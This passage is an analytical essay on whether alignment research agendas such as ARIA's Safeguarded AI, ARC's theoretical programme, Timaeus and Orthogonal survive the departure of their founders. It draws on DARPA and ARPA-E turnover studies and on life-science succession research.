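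The radio survived because the person in charge still cared about it and had a lucky conversation. DARPA has succeeded overall despite high turnover. The armed forces adopted something from 12 of the 18 initiatives that began in 1991, or about 67%, whereas Richardson and colleagues would have expected 18% to 25% based on industrial experience. They warned that 1991 may have been an unusually safe year, and they had no comparable group of programmes with longer-serving managers.

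The findings from the two agencies are compatible because the ARPA-E study mostly follows projects until the contract ends, while the DARPA study examines whether anyone used the results. A research team with a signed contract can manage without the official who chose it, but somebody has to persuade a customer to adopt the finished product.

Safeguarded AI is approaching this stage without a permanent owner for its tools. Ammann was davidad's deputy, so she is not the kind of successor the companies complained about. If she does favour the parts she started, the theorists' shared definition is more likely to suffer than the cybersecurity projects. Richardson and colleagues recommended matching each manager's time at DARPA to the length of their projects. ARIA's usual three-year appointments are shorter than the programme, which lasts about four years.

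### The Alignment Research Center without Christiano

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) is a closer comparison. Paul Christiano founded it to work on his own theoretical agenda, which aims to find mechanistic explanations of what neural networks do and use them to detect and correct misalignment. In 2024 he left to work on AI safety for the US government.

Jacob Hilton, a mathematician who had worked at OpenAI, took charge of ARC. LLMpeople's profile *Jacob Hilton* lists him as its executive director. ARC kept the agenda but narrowed its target. *Competing with sampling*, from 4o4-ai, explains that since 2025 ARC has tried to estimate properties of a network's outputs more efficiently than by running the network on random inputs.

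The target matters for safety because random testing is poor at finding rare disasters. If a tester tries a million random inputs and sees no catastrophe, the true rate is probably below about 3 in a million. A system that handles a billion requests could still fail about 3,000 times. ARC hopes a description of the network's internal structure could give a better estimate for the same amount of computation.

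The work seems to have gone well. In a post on the Alignment Research Center (ARC) website, a researcher who first interned there in 2022 wrote that conceptual and theoretical progress in 2025 was the fastest they had seen, and attributed most of it to the new target. This is an insider's opinion, but the researcher had also seen ARC under Christiano.

ARC also had people besides its founder to draw on. Two of its research posts credit at least nine people other than Christiano. David Matolcsi, a former ARC researcher who knows the agenda well, has published a series of posts that sets out its overall vision and examines several obstacles to it. The early explanations of OAA, by contrast, relied on conversations with davidad.

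Christiano has since returned as executive director. In *Returning to ARC*, he said he would spend most of the next six months advancing the research agenda. Hilton stayed as vice-president of research, and Christiano expected ARC to grow quickly.

Christiano's return makes the case harder to interpret. ARC shows that an alignment agenda can continue, and the choice of problems can even improve, while someone else runs the organization. But one of the two posts lists him among the collaborators, so he may have contributed before he took his job back. His colleagues also knew that he was still interested and might return. He evidently thinks the agenda will make more progress with him in charge, and he may be right.

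ARC's experience is a better guide to Timaeus than to Safeguarded AI. ARC employed the researchers who knew the work, so they could continue it under Hilton without waiting for a contract. If Murfet took a government post for a year or two, Hoogland, Wang and their colleagues could probably continue the work at Timaeus, as long as Irving and Resolution's funder still wanted it.

Tamsin Leake founded another such organization, Orthogonal, in 2023 around her own proposal, QACI ("question-answer counterfactual interval"). The idea was to give an AI a goal written entirely in mathematics, defined through the answer a person would have given if asked a different question. It is unclear what became of Orthogonal or whether anyone is still developing QACI, so Orthogonal can't be counted as a survival or a failure.

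Cases like this make survival look more common than it is, because people looking for examples of succession tend to find the organizations that had a successor. ARIA publishes a notice when a director leaves, and ARC's website is full of new work, but a small group that runs out of money or enthusiasm may never announce that it has stopped.

### What carries over to a small field

Alignment has far fewer people who could replace a leading researcher than the life sciences do. When a prominent biologist dies, thousands of others already have laboratories, students and grants, and some can take up the questions the biologist was studying. In a subject where outsiders publish ten papers a year, an 8.6% increase adds less than one paper a year.

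On the other hand, a young field has had less time to develop barriers to newcomers. Murfet and davidad both came from other fields, and neither had to wait for an older star to leave. If newcomers can enter freely, a departure creates few new openings, and the field mostly loses a good researcher.

Alignment researchers may also have less time. When a star life scientist died, the loss took several years to show in their coauthors' output. If superintelligence is as close as Resolution's founders fear, it could arrive before an alignment agenda that had lost its originator showed any drop in output. A replacement agenda that needed five years to mature would be too late.

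The findings on startups probably apply to Timaeus and Safeguarded AI better than those on professors do. Both were only a few years old in 2026 and had no long-established customers or institutions to support them if their founders left. But they depend on grants rather than sales, and a funder can decide to keep paying through a bad year, which customers usually won't do.

A donor who wants progress on alignment by any route may not care much whether SLT or OAA survives. If Murfet left and several mathematicians came in with better ideas, the donor could be pleased even if nobody worked on SLT again. It is reasonable to hope that newcomers would bring better ideas, since in the life sciences the newcomers' papers were unusually likely to be highly cited.

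Someone who thinks that only proofs can make a superintelligence safe would consider an active new field a failure if it had given up on proofs, however often its papers were cited. Citations show which ideas other researchers found useful, but not whether an abandoned agenda would have worked.
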